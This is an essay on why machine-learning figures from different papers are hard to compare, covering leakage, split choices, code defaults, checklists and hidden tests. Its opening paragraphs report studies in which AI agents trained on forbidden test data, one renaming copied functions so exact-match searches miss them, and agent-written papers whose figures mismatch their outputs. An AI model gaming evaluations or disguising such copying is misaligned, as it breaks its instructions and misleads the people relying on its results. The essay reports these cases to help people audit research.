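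*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found agents training on test data. Each agent had ten hours to train a small language model for a benchmark and was told not to use the test questions. A language model checked the agents' code and flagged 23 violations by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times in its training data. In one run, Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test but renamed the functions, which a search for exact copies would miss.

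The counts don't show how often current agents leak test data, because newer agents have replaced those in both studies and the language model that checked the code may have made mistakes.

Luo and colleagues also tested how much material an auditor needs to detect leakage. They had a language model judge 200 agent-written projects, half of which contained leakage, mostly planted by the team. Its accuracy was 45.5% with the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 80% with the code and logs. With that extra material, it caught 83% of the leaks but also wrongly flagged 22% of the clean projects. At those rates, if only one project in ten had leakage, about 30% of the flagged projects would actually have it, so someone would need to check each one.

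A sensible first step is to check that the figure matches the experiment's own output files. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined 117 agent-written papers and found mismatches between the two in 5% of those by Codex, the agent with the fewest integrity problems. But outsiders often lack the files to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) sampled 26 works, mostly research agents, and found that developers release code more often than the material needed to verify a paper's claims.

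## Comparing figures from different papers

Two papers without leakage may still have used different protocols. A reader can check whether their figures are comparable as follows:

1. Decide what the comparison is for, such as choosing a model for next year's patients.
2. Write down each figure's protocol in the same nine fields: test cases, split unit, cut-off date, training size, tuning, pooling, metric, baseline, and whether the authors ran each result themselves or copied it. Where the paper and its code give no answer, write "not stated".
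3. Mark every field where the entries differ or one is missing.
4. For each marked field, judge whether the difference could be as large as the gap between the two figures.
5. Compare the figures if none of the differences could matter. Otherwise, rerun the methods under one protocol if the data and code are public, and decline to compare them if not.

### Three figures for one task

Suppose three models, each from a different paper, predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. All use the same public dataset of 10,000 stays from 2015 to 2022.

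| Field | Paper A, held-out | Paper B, chronological | Paper C, pooled out-of-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported MAE** | **2.1 days** | **2.6 days** | **2.3 days** |
| Test cases | 2,000 random stays | All 1,500 stays in 2022 | All 10,000 stays |
| Split unit | Stay | Stay | Patient |
| Cut-off | None | 1 January 2022 | None |
| Training size | 8,000 | 8,500 | About 8,000 per model |
| Tuning | On validation data | On validation data | Best of five settings on the same folds |
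| Pooling | One test set | One test set | One score over all folds |
| Metric | MAE | MAE | MAE |
| Baseline (training median) | 3.0 days | 4.0 days | 3.0 days |
| Copied or rerun | All own runs | All own runs | Baseline copied from A |

A has the lowest MAE and B the highest, but B's test cases are harder to predict. Always predicting the training median gives an MAE of 4.0 days on B's test cases and 3.0 on A's. B's skill score is therefore 1 − 2.6/4.0 = 0.35, against 0.30 for A. This doesn't prove that B's method is better, because the training data also differed. A's model, unlike B's, was trained on stays from the same years as its test cases. To compare how well the two methods would predict next year's patients, someone has to refit A's method on the stays before 2022 and test it on those in 2022.

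A and C are easier to compare. Their training sizes match, pooling makes no difference to an MAE, and choosing among five settings on 10,000 cases should lower C's error very little. The main difference is the split unit. Many of A's test patients have another stay in the training data, while none of C's do.

If both papers release their individual predictions, a reader can remove the effect of patients shared between training and test data without refitting either model. C's out-of-fold predictions cover all 2,000 of A's test stays. The reader can compare the two methods on only the patients with a single stay in the dataset, because no prediction for them came from a model trained on their data. Suppose 1,200 stays remain, with an MAE of 2.4 days for A and 2.2 for C. If a significance test supports the gap, C's method has the lower error on new patients, and A's 2.1 was low because of patients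 who were also in its training data. Returning patients may still differ from those who don't return, so the result applies only to patients with one stay.

C's baseline of 3.0 days also needs correcting. It comes from A's 2,000 test stays rather than C's 10,000, so a skill score calculated from it would mix two sets of cases. The data are public, so the reader can recalculate the baseline using C's stays.

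### When the labels match but the scores don't

The nine fields are only as reliable as the papers' descriptions. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on networks that are pretrained on satellite images and then adapted by other teams to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. They used language models to extract 11,488 results, then grouped those with the same model, benchmark, metric, method of adaptation and share of the training data. Of these groups, 252 included results from at least two papers.

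The median gap between the highest and lowest score in a group was 0.1 percentage points. But the gap was at least 5 points in 47 groups and at least 10 in 18. Changing the random seed typically moves such scores by about one point.

The small median gap is limited evidence that papers agree independently, because a paper that copies a score from another matches it exactly. Some of the large gaps may be errors in the audit. Five people checked a sample of 35 extracted results, and a majority of them accepted 30. Most disagreements concerned the labels for the protocol or the share of training data, so a few groups probably combine results that shouldn't be compared.

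One of the largest gaps is between published scores for CROMA, a pretrained model, on a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations. The score is the mean IoU over the classes, from 0 to 100. The paper that introduced DOFA, a rival model, reports 30.1 for CROMA, and the paper that introduced SatDiFuser reports 62.2.

The two teams may have run different experiments, so this may not be a failed replication. CROMA turns an image into a set of features, and a second network, the decoder, turns those features into a map. The SatDiFuser team used the UPerNet decoder, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell whether the teams' decoders and other settings matched.

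The audit's list of the ten largest gaps includes two more models on the same benchmark:

| Model | Lowest published score | Score in the SatDiFuser paper |
|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 (DOFA paper) | 62.2 |
| DOFA | 27.7 (TerraFM paper) | 53.9 |
| Satlas | 25.1 (TerraFM paper) | 49.1 |

All three scores are about twice as high in the SatDiFuser paper, but the models rank in the same order. A mistake in running CROMA would have affected only CROMA, so the cause is more likely a difference in the set-up the models share, such as the decoder. Readers can compare scores within the SatDiFuser paper, but not with those from the other two papers.

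A quick way to check whether two papers used the same protocol is to compare their scores for a method that both tested. If the scores differ a lot, the protocols probably differ too. If they are identical, one paper may have copied its score from the other. Often this comparison is impossible because the papers share no benchmark. Of the 143 papers with usable data, 50 used none of the field's ten most common benchmarks.

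### Differences that only the code reveals

Some choices that affect a model's error never appear in its paper. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, read the official code of 16 forecasting models. These models predict up to 720 steps ahead, and researchers test them on every possible window of the test period.

Software scores the windows in batches, and a setting that many codebases have inherited discards the last batch without warning if it is incomplete. For example, a common benchmark of hourly readings from electricity transformers has a test period of four 30-day months, or 2,880 hours. Each window needs 720 future hours to check the forecast against, which leaves 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161 windows.

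| Batch size | Full batches | Windows scored | Windows dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,161 | 2,161 | 0 |
| 32 | 67 | 2,144 | 17 |
| 512 | 4 | 2,048 | 113 |

The same model can have a different reported error on a machine with more memory, just because its user chose larger batches. Suppose a model's mean squared error (MSE) is 0.40 on the first 2,048 windows and 0.60 on the last 113. Its error over all the windows is 0.410, but with a batch size of 512 the software reports 0.400 because it leaves out the last 113 windows, which don't fill a batch.

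A difference of 0.010 is enough to change a ranking in this field. On the same benchmark, three of the models in the audit have average MSEs of 0.403, 0.404 and 0.406. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) includes an illustrative results table in which three methods from 2025 score 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on another dataset. The ranking also depends on the metric, since the method with the lowest MSE in that table has the highest MAE.

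Six of the 16 repositories drop windows by default. A seventh, S-Mamba, has the setting on but loses no windows because it tests them one at a time. xPatch keeps the setting on to match older published baselines and points users to separate results without it. That makes sense within one table, but its default figures are not comparable with results from corrected code.

Another choice is how much of the past the model receives as input. The table gives the MSE of one model, CycleNet, for three input lengths. The last column gives the range of MSE across six other models that all received 720 steps of input.

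| Dataset (hourly) | 96 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps | Six other models, 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 | 0.386–0.418 |
| Electricity use | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.160–0.172 |
| Transformers (ETTh1) | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 | 0.403–0.453 |

On the traffic data, a longer input lowered CycleNet's error by 0.080, more than the 0.032 gap between the best and worst of the other models. This is probably because traffic has a weekly cycle of 168 hours, and a 96-hour input covers only four days. On the transformer data, the effect was smaller than the gap between models, and the middle input length worked best, so using the longest input everywhere would not make every comparison fair. Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend reporting each model both at a common input length and at its own best length.

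A model's name may not identify the version that produced a published error figure. The PhaseFormer paper lists about 1,200 parameters for most datasets, but its released script for the traffic data builds versions with about 39,000 to 276,000. Ait Yahia and colleagues, who audited PhaseFormer and other models, could not determine which version produced the published traffic errors.

### When a new split changes the task

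Two papers can use the same images but give their models different tasks. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular collection of children's chest X-rays, labelled as normal or pneumonia. Its creators released 5,216 images for training, 16 for validation and 624 for testing. Some researchers keep the official test set, while others pool all the images and split them again.

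To test what effect pooling could have, Vangala and colleagues trained a model using only properties of the X-ray files, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, and not the images themselves. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on ill children and its accuracy on healthy children, for which guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training images and 0.496 on the official test set.

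The training images of ill and healthy children must therefore have been processed differently, a difference that is absent from the official test set. If the two sets were pooled and re-split, about 89% of the new test images would come from the original training set, where the file properties are almost enough to identify the diagnosis. A high score would then not show whether a model can tell healthy lungs from ill ones or only one kind of file from another. Image networks don't receive the file size, so the experiment doesn't prove that they use this shortcut, but the dimensions and compression can leave traces in the image itself.

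Published scores on this collection come from both designs. One team reported 93.7% accuracy after pooling the images and re-splitting them, and another reported 98.8% from cross-validation on the pooled images. ViT-B/16, the network with the highest AUC in the new study, had an accuracy of 85.8% on the official test set. Its task was harder, so the lower figure doesn't show that it is a worse network.

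The study also compares how much the choice of network and the training method affect AUC. Researchers can freeze a pretrained network and train only a final layer on the X-rays, or they can fine-tune the whole network. Vangala and colleagues state that eight fine-tuned networks differ by 0.026 in AUC, less than the average change of 0.044 between freezing and fine-tuning. However, their results tables list AUCs from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081. If the tables are right, the best and worst networks differ by more than the average effect of freezing. Freezing still matters, since it changed one network's AUC by 0.103. A paper that doesn't report whether the network was frozen leaves out a difference large enough to reverse many comparisons.

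### Whether rankings survive a change of split

A reader who only wants to know which method is better needs the ranking to stay the same, even if the scores change. Researchers have examined whether it does for recommender systems, which predict the next product or film a user will choose.

Many recommender systems are trained on all but each user's last choice and tested on that one. This is called leave-one-out, although it is a single split, not the cross-validation method of the same name. The training data can then include choices made after the one being predicted. If one user's last purchase was in March 2020 and another user kept buying until 2023, the model predicts the March 2020 purchase after learning what was popular three years later. A global temporal split avoids this by using one cut-off date for everyone.

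Papers that use the same data often split it differently. *CVTT* (2022) points to two papers that both used Amazon and Yelp data, one with a random split and the other with leave-one-out. *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models* (2020) found that 8 of the 17 papers it analysed tested on each user's last item or basket.

*Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) compared putting each user's records in random order with putting them in date order, and testing on a tenth of the records with testing on only the last one. The order seemed to affect the ranking of methods more than the amount held out.

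*Time to Split* (2025) compared leave-one-out with global temporal splits. Leave-one-out agreed less well with more realistic evaluations and could distort the ranking of models. With a global split, the evaluator must also decide which of a user's later choices to predict. Predicting the last one, or one at random, agreed well with the most realistic option, predicting each later choice in turn. Predicting only the first agreed less well.

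When two papers both used a global cut-off, it matters less that one predicted the last choice and the other a random one. Rankings from leave-one-out and from a global cut-off are much less safe to combine, and papers may not make clear which they used. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 517 papers and found that splits with similar names can involve different experimental conditions.

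### Rerunning simple methods on published splits

Rerunning every method often takes too much computation, but a reader can at least run a lightweight one on each paper's own split. Podstawski (2026) did this in *Big Claims, Small Margins* for GraphLLMs, which apply large language models to networks of linked texts. A typical task is to predict the subject of each paper in a citation network.

Podstawski took the splits from three studies, which gave 24 tasks, and tuned four simple baselines on the validation data alone. The reference for each task was the highest score its source study reported for any method based on a language model. One baseline, Correct & Smooth, starts with a classifier based on word frequencies and adjusts its predictions using the known labels of linked texts.

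Correct & Smooth was a median of 2.3 percentage points behind the reference. The comparison favours the reference, which is the best of several methods chosen by test score. Correct & Smooth still came within 3 points or did better on 15 of the 24 tasks, with results ranging from 3.5 points ahead on Amazon products to 10.9 behind on Reddit users. The language-model method was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where significance could be tested, and significantly worse on one. Many of the published gains are therefore real, but on many tasks they are much smaller than a comparison with weak baselines would suggest.

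Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the papers use the same split. On one split of the PubMed citation network, two papers report 94.23% and 81.76% for the same method, GraphGPT. The script released with the lower-scoring paper uses a particular kind of text feature, which the other paper may not have used. Matching scores can also be misleading, because one paper may have copied them from another. In one part of the results table for a method called KCoT, all 32 baseline scores are identical to those in an earlier paper, and Podstawski found no statement that the authors had copied them.

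Rerunning released code can also give misleading figures, because the code can contain mistakes. The code for another study loaded the texts of the Cora citation network from one file and the labels from a second file that lists the papers in a different order. Podstawski rebuilt this loading step and trained a word-frequency classifier on the result, which scored 29.1% with the mismatched labels and 80.9% with the correct ones.

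A rerun should start by reproducing a well-known result. Podstawski first ran two standard graph networks on three public splits and came within 0.5 points of the published accuracy each time.

### Why no fixed correction works

A reader cannot convert a random-split error into a chronological error by adding a standard amount, because the effect of a protocol depends on the model.

If even two models genuinely swap places when the protocol changes, no formula that always gives a higher result for a higher input can convert every model's error under one protocol into its error under the other. Such a formula, whether it adds a fixed amount or does something more complicated, would keep the models in the same order. Alve and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when their forest beat the seasonal average under a random split but lost to it on future years.

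The pneumonia study shows how far off a standard correction can be. Vangala and colleagues scored the same fine-tuned networks on the same test images twice, once with the default decision threshold of 0.5 and once with a threshold chosen on validation data. The table gives the balanced accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Default threshold | Chosen threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
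| ResNet-18 | 0.723 | 0.768 | +0.045 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.742 | 0.811 | +0.069 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.679 | 0.775 | +0.096 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.709 | 0.828 | +0.119 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.642 | 0.784 | +0.142 |

The average change across the nine networks in the study was 0.090. Adding 0.090 to the default scores would give 0.813 for ResNet-18, which is 0.045 too high, and 0.732 for EfficientNet-B0, which is 0.052 too low. The adjusted scores would also put ResNet-18 ahead of ResNet-50, when it is actually 0.060 behind.

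Freezing has equally uneven effects, although it changes the fitted model as well as the score. Fine-tuning raised the AUC of EfficientNet-B0 from 0.790 to 0.893 but left DenseNet-121 at 0.946, so DenseNet-121 fell from second to sixth among the eight pretrained networks.

Leakage can make a published error figure too low or too high, and readers sometimes can't tell which. *Next Period Recommendation Reality Check* (2021) cites a comparison of recommender systems in which training on data from after the test date made some methods more accurate and others less.

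Results from similar models can still give a rough idea of how much a protocol matters. In the table, switching thresholds changed balanced accuracy by 0.045 to 0.142. If one paper reports 0.70 with the default threshold and another reports 0.95 with a chosen threshold, the gap of 0.25 is larger than any of these changes. The second method would probably do better on the same test images, but nobody can calculate by how much.

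### Declining to compare

When a difference matters and a rerun isn't possible, the reader should leave the methods unranked. Even careful authors find this hard. *PriorNet* (Vedernikov, 2026) presents a model that estimates how engaged people are from videos of their faces, and tests it on four datasets. The paper explains the protocol for each dataset, such as a public validation split, a held-out test set or an average over five folds. It also leaves some studies out of its tables because their protocols don't match.

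For DAiSEE, one of the four datasets, the paper warns that earlier studies used different protocols and that its table isn't a strict ranking. Yet a later summary lists a gain of 1.58 points over the "strongest prior comparable result" on DAiSEE. On another dataset, PAFE, earlier neural networks scored 0.62, 0.64 and 0.68 when given 5, 10 and 20 seconds of video, respectively. The summary lists a gain of 0.040 on PAFE over a method whose clip length the table doesn't give. The summary omits the warnings that apply to these two gains.

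Two methods' results can be useful even when they don't justify a ranking. In the hospital example, the methods in papers A and B beat the training median by 30% and 35%, each on its own test cases. A hospital can conclude that both methods have some ability to predict length of stay, and test both on its own recent patients before choosing one.

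## Publishing a figure that others can compare

Readers often can't compare two published figures because the researchers didn't release something they already had, such as the list of test cases or the individual predictions. Releasing these takes little work at publication and is often impossible later. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a check of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, which found that 93% did not share it.

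### What each release makes possible

The first thing to release is a file with one row per case, listing a permanent identifier, the patient or site the case belongs to, and the fold or set (training, validation or test) it was assigned to. With this file, a later team can test a new method on the same cases, and anyone with the data can check whether any patient or duplicate case appears on both sides of the split. A random seed is not a substitute, because the same seed can produce a different split if the software or row order changes.

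If a paper also lists each case's true answer and prediction, a reader can switch to another metric, compare two methods' errors case by case, or keep only the cases that meet both papers' criteria, all without fitting a model.

Teams that use the same version of shared evaluation code calculate the metric in the same way. Corley and colleagues point to lm-evaluation-harness, a package for scoring language models that numbers each version of a task. Most satellite-image benchmarks provide only data, splits and example scripts, so teams still differ in how they crop images or average the IoU over classes. Shared code can also spread a mistake, as happened with the inherited setting that drops forecast windows, so authors should release their predictions as well.

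A common baseline shows how hard each paper's test cases were, provided that every author defines it in the same way.

Reporting results under a second protocol takes the most work because it requires refitting the models, but no file from the first protocol can replace those results. In the hospital example, paper A could have made its method directly comparable with paper B's by adding B's chronological test.

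### What stored predictions can and can't fix

The invented file below holds out-of-fold predictions for six hospital stays. Each hospital is one fold, so the model that predicts hospital A's stays was trained on hospital B's, and vice versa.

| Stay | Hospital | Year | True days | Predicted days | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2021 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 2021 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
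| 3 | A | 2022 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 2022 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | B | 2021 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | B | 2022 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even if the paper reported only one of the following figures, a reader could calculate the others.

| Figure | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled MAE | 14 / 6 | 2.33 |
| MAE averaged over hospitals | (1.5 + 4) / 2 | 2.75 |
| MAE for stays after 1 January 2022 | 9 / 3 | 3.00 |
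| Pooled RMSE | √(44 / 6) | 2.71 |
| Pooled MAE of the training median | 22 / 6 | 3.67 |

The model that predicted hospital A's 2022 stays had trained on stay 6, which is also from 2022, so the 3.00 is not the error of a chronological test.

Readers also can't tell from stored predictions what the error would have been with more training data or without a leaky input. If the published figure comes from the best of many settings, the bootstrap correction by Tsamardinos and colleagues works only when the file also includes predictions from the rejected settings.

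Released predictions let others recompute a published figure, but not test the system on new data. Daly and Olukoya released the predictions of a system that detects depression in recorded interviews. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) used these files to reproduce the system's five-fold result, a mean macro-F1 of 0.955. To learn how the system would do on other collections of interviews, they had to rerun it, and it did much worse there.

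### A statement that fixes the protocol

A typical description of a result leaves most of the protocol open:

> We evaluated our model using five-fold cross-validation and achieved a mean absolute error of 2.3 days, outperforming previous methods.

The reader can't tell whether patients occur in several folds, how the authors tuned the model, or whether they ran the previous methods themselves. About 80 words are enough to settle these points:

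> We predicted length of stay for all 10,000 stays (2015–2022) by five-fold cross-validation, keeping each patient's stays in one fold and using no date cut-off. We fitted each model and its data preparation on about 8,000 training stays. We chose among five settings by inner three-fold cross-validation, also grouped by patient. The pooled MAE was 2.3 days (95% interval 2.2–2.4, resampling patients). Predicting the training median, a baseline we ran ourselves, gave 3.0 days. We have made the fold assignments, predictions and evaluation code (version 1.2) public.

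### What existing checklists cover

Several groups have listed what authors should report. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets alongside their survey of leakage, and both were later among the 19 researchers who wrote REFORMS. For medicine, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated an older checklist for prediction models. The satellite-image and pneumonia studies each end with a shorter list.

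| List | Meant for | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model info sheet | Research that uses a model's score as scientific evidence | 21 questions, supporting three arguments: training and test data are separate, every input is legitimate, and the test cases represent the population in the claim |
| REFORMS | The same | 32 items, including splits or folds, tuning, baselines, leakage, uncertainty and the exact version of the code |
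| TRIPOD+AI | Medical prediction models | 27 items, including the division of the data, tuning, thresholds, differences between training and test data, confidence intervals, and access to data and code |
| Six proposals by Corley and colleagues | Pretrained satellite-image models | Release the weights; test on a shared core of benchmarks; mark baselines as copied or rerun; report variation over repeats; build one evaluation tool; separate the effect of new data from that of a new design |
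| Seven items by Vangala and colleagues | Biomedical classifiers | Split; frozen or fine-tuned network; threshold and how the authors chose it; a metric that reveals class imbalance; calibration; uncertainty or a paired test; a check for differences between training and test data |

Under the copied-or-rerun proposal, authors must give the source paper and its protocol for a copied score, and the configuration for a rerun score. If a rerun score differs greatly from the published one, Corley and colleagues want authors to say so rather than quietly replace the old figure. They also recommend at least three complete repeats where resources allow.

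Vangala and colleagues link each of their items to an effect they measured. For example, they calibrated their networks with a common method, adjusting the probabilities on validation data. The average calibration error on the official test set fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it rose in 9 of 26 runs. Stating that "the model was calibrated" therefore means little without naming the data used to fit and check the calibration.

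TRIPOD+AI has no item on case identifiers or per-case predictions, so a study could satisfy the whole checklist without letting anyone rebuild its folds. REFORMS comes closer because it has an item for a script that reproduces every result, but such scripts can be hard to run. Kapoor and colleagues describe a journal issue whose editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers from their code and data, and succeeded with seven. A plain file of predictions is much easier to keep usable because it doesn't depend on old software.

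### Whether checklists change practice

Kapoor and Narayanan found that their info sheets would have exposed the leaks in all four civil-war papers. This is weak evidence, because they already knew about the leaks when they tried the sheets. An author who hasn't noticed a leak can honestly answer that there is none. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) adds that someone who invented results could fill in REFORMS just as easily. The REFORMS team itself calls a checklist "far from enough" in AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

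The most encouraging figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where about half of papers came with code and data in 2018 and over 75% did in 2019, when it introduced a checklist. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes the checklist as only one part of a wider programme that year, so it may not explain the whole increase. The 75% seems to describe the final versions of accepted papers. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) notes that only 38.8% of authors said they had provided code when they first submitted, and that the share fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it.

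Magnusson and colleagues studied the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences. For eight of ten items, authors claimed to report the item more often than it appeared in a hand-checked sample of 50 papers from before the checklist. Some of that increase may arise because the later rates rely on authors' own claims, while the earlier ones come from an outsider's check. The claimed rates barely changed from one conference to the next.

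In medicine, *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared 522 abstracts on orthopaedic prediction models from the 18 months before and after TRIPOD+AI appeared. The share with confidence intervals went from 18.7% to 16.6%, and none of the four reporting items improved significantly. Many of the later studies probably began before the guidance existed, and Singh scored all the abstracts alone. But authors often ignore older guidance too. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* found that only 6 of 140 studies cited the original TRIPOD, and that the median study followed 57% of it.

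Randomized trials give a cleaner test, though none of those below concerned machine learning. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, *PLOS ONE* asked for a completed checklist with about half of 1,689 manuscripts on animal studies. No manuscript in either group complied fully, and only one item improved, the description of how the animals were kept, from 52% to 74%. *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) tested a writing template with the required items built in, which was given to health researchers. Their manuscripts reported 57% of items completely, against 50% in the control group, but only 37 manuscripts were returned and the difference was not significant.

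However, *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites a study in which reporting improved more at ten Nature journals that made a checklist compulsory than at comparable journals. Compulsion alone may still not be enough, since the review of 210 cross-validation studies found invalid tests just as often in journals with stricter policies. I think journals would gain more by using a short program to check that the split file matches the data and that the released predictions give the headline figure.

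### Standard, random and deliberately hard splits

Many public datasets come with an official split, which settles much of the protocol. Every paper tests on the same cases, so the scores are easier to compare. But the official split is only one of many possible splits, and researchers keep making choices based on results from the same test set.

Ishikawa and Duke measured how unstable one such ranking is by training 96 combinations of inputs and learning methods on E-DAIC, a widely used set of interviews for detecting depression. Its official split has 163 people for training, 56 for validation and 56 for testing. The combination that did best in cross-validation on the 219 non-test people came 20th on the official test set, and the one that did best on the test set came 41st in cross-validation. When the researchers resampled the 56 test people, the test-set winner came first only 32% of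 the time. The cross-validated ranking may also be wrong, since many of the 96 combinations were probably too close to separate with so few people.

Gorman and Bedrick argued in 2019 that language researchers should use random splits, because systems ranked differently on random splits than on the standard one. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are also too easy, since the training and test texts still come from the same collection. They tried one harder split that put the longest sentences in the test set, and another that held out the nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen text, repeating this to approximate the greatest possible difference between training and test data. They compared results on all the splits with results on new texts of a similar kind. For five of their seven tasks, the table gives the share of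 a random guesser's errors that the model avoided.

| Task | Standard | Random | Longest sentences | Most dissimilar texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Predicting emojis | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
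| Classifying news | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits were too optimistic on all seven tasks. Holding out dissimilar texts came closer on average, but it was too optimistic on four tasks and too pessimistic on three. Random splits also ranked two versions of the part-of-speech tagger differently than new texts did. Removing the tagger's last layer lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on new texts.

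Despite these results, random splits can still suit some purposes. The tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and its new texts came from the Xinhua news agency. Someone who will tag only more of the *Journal* may find the random-split figure accurate enough. A hard split is most useful when it reproduces a known difficulty, such as longer sentences. It should also not depend on the models under test, because cases chosen because one model fails on them would favour the others. *Splytters* (2026), a software library for making hard splits, therefore builds them from the data alone.

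A sensible compromise is to report results on the official split for comparison with older papers, on several random splits to show how stable the ranking is, and on one hard split that resembles the intended use.

### Whether reuse wears out a test set

If hundreds of teams keep whatever scores well on one test set, some of their gains will come from luck with those particular cases. The best-known check was in 2019, when Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had been a benchmark for almost a decade. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. Vangala and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of a drop that the original test had not revealed.

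Reuse of the old test set doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the drop. The models kept nearly the same order, and a gain on the old images usually came with a larger gain on the new ones. If researchers had merely adapted to the old test set, the gains on the new images should have been smaller. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected the new images. After they corrected for this bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

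This is reassuring for large test sets like ImageNet's, which has 50,000 images. E-DAIC's has only 56 people, so chance differences between models are far larger and choosing a model by test score does more harm. The same worry applies to the shared benchmarks that Corley and colleagues propose. They accept that a fixed core of benchmarks can reward gains specific to those benchmarks, and suggest releasing the core in numbered versions and adding test data from other regions and later dates.

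### Hidden and prospective tests

An organizer can keep the test answers secret so that entrants can't train on them directly. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that an independent third party prepare the data, set the metric, score all entries on a secret test set and publish a leaderboard. They warn that fields which adopt this arrangement tend to pursue a single accuracy metric and neglect everything else.

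Teams can choose models by test score even when the test set is hidden, because every leaderboard score reveals a little information about it. The best of many entries therefore tends to look more accurate than it is. Organizers can limit the number of entries and calculate the final ranking on a second hidden set that has not been used to give teams feedback.

A prospective test goes further, because teams submit their predictions before the outcomes exist, so nobody can have trained on the answers or used them to choose a model. Park and colleagues came close to this in 2025 when they tested GPT-5 on newly released benchmark results. Its error was about the same on these as on older results, so there was no sign that memorized scores had reduced it, though 79 new results are too few to rule out an effect of a point or two. The results already existed when GPT-5 predicted them, so a fully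 prospective version would have to collect the predictions before anyone ran the benchmarks.

### What these practices cost

Privacy is the main obstacle to releasing medical predictions, because a rare diagnosis and an admission date may be enough to identify someone. Kapoor and colleagues suggest publishing synthetic data that imitates the real records. Others can then run the code, but they can't confirm the published error. Authors can instead give approved researchers access to the full file, or release coded identifiers and errors without dates, although readers then can't calculate the error after a cut-off date.

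Someone has to maintain shared tools and hidden tests for years, correcting mistakes and numbering each new version. Prospective tests are slow. A team that forecasts patient outcomes a year ahead must wait at least a year for its score, and by then it may have replaced the model.

Publishing the test answers lets readers recalculate every figure, but the answers can end up in the training data of later models. Keeping them hidden prevents this, but readers must then rely on the organizer's calculations. Organizers who regularly collect new data can avoid both problems by publishing each test set, with all the predictions made on it, once the next one is ready.
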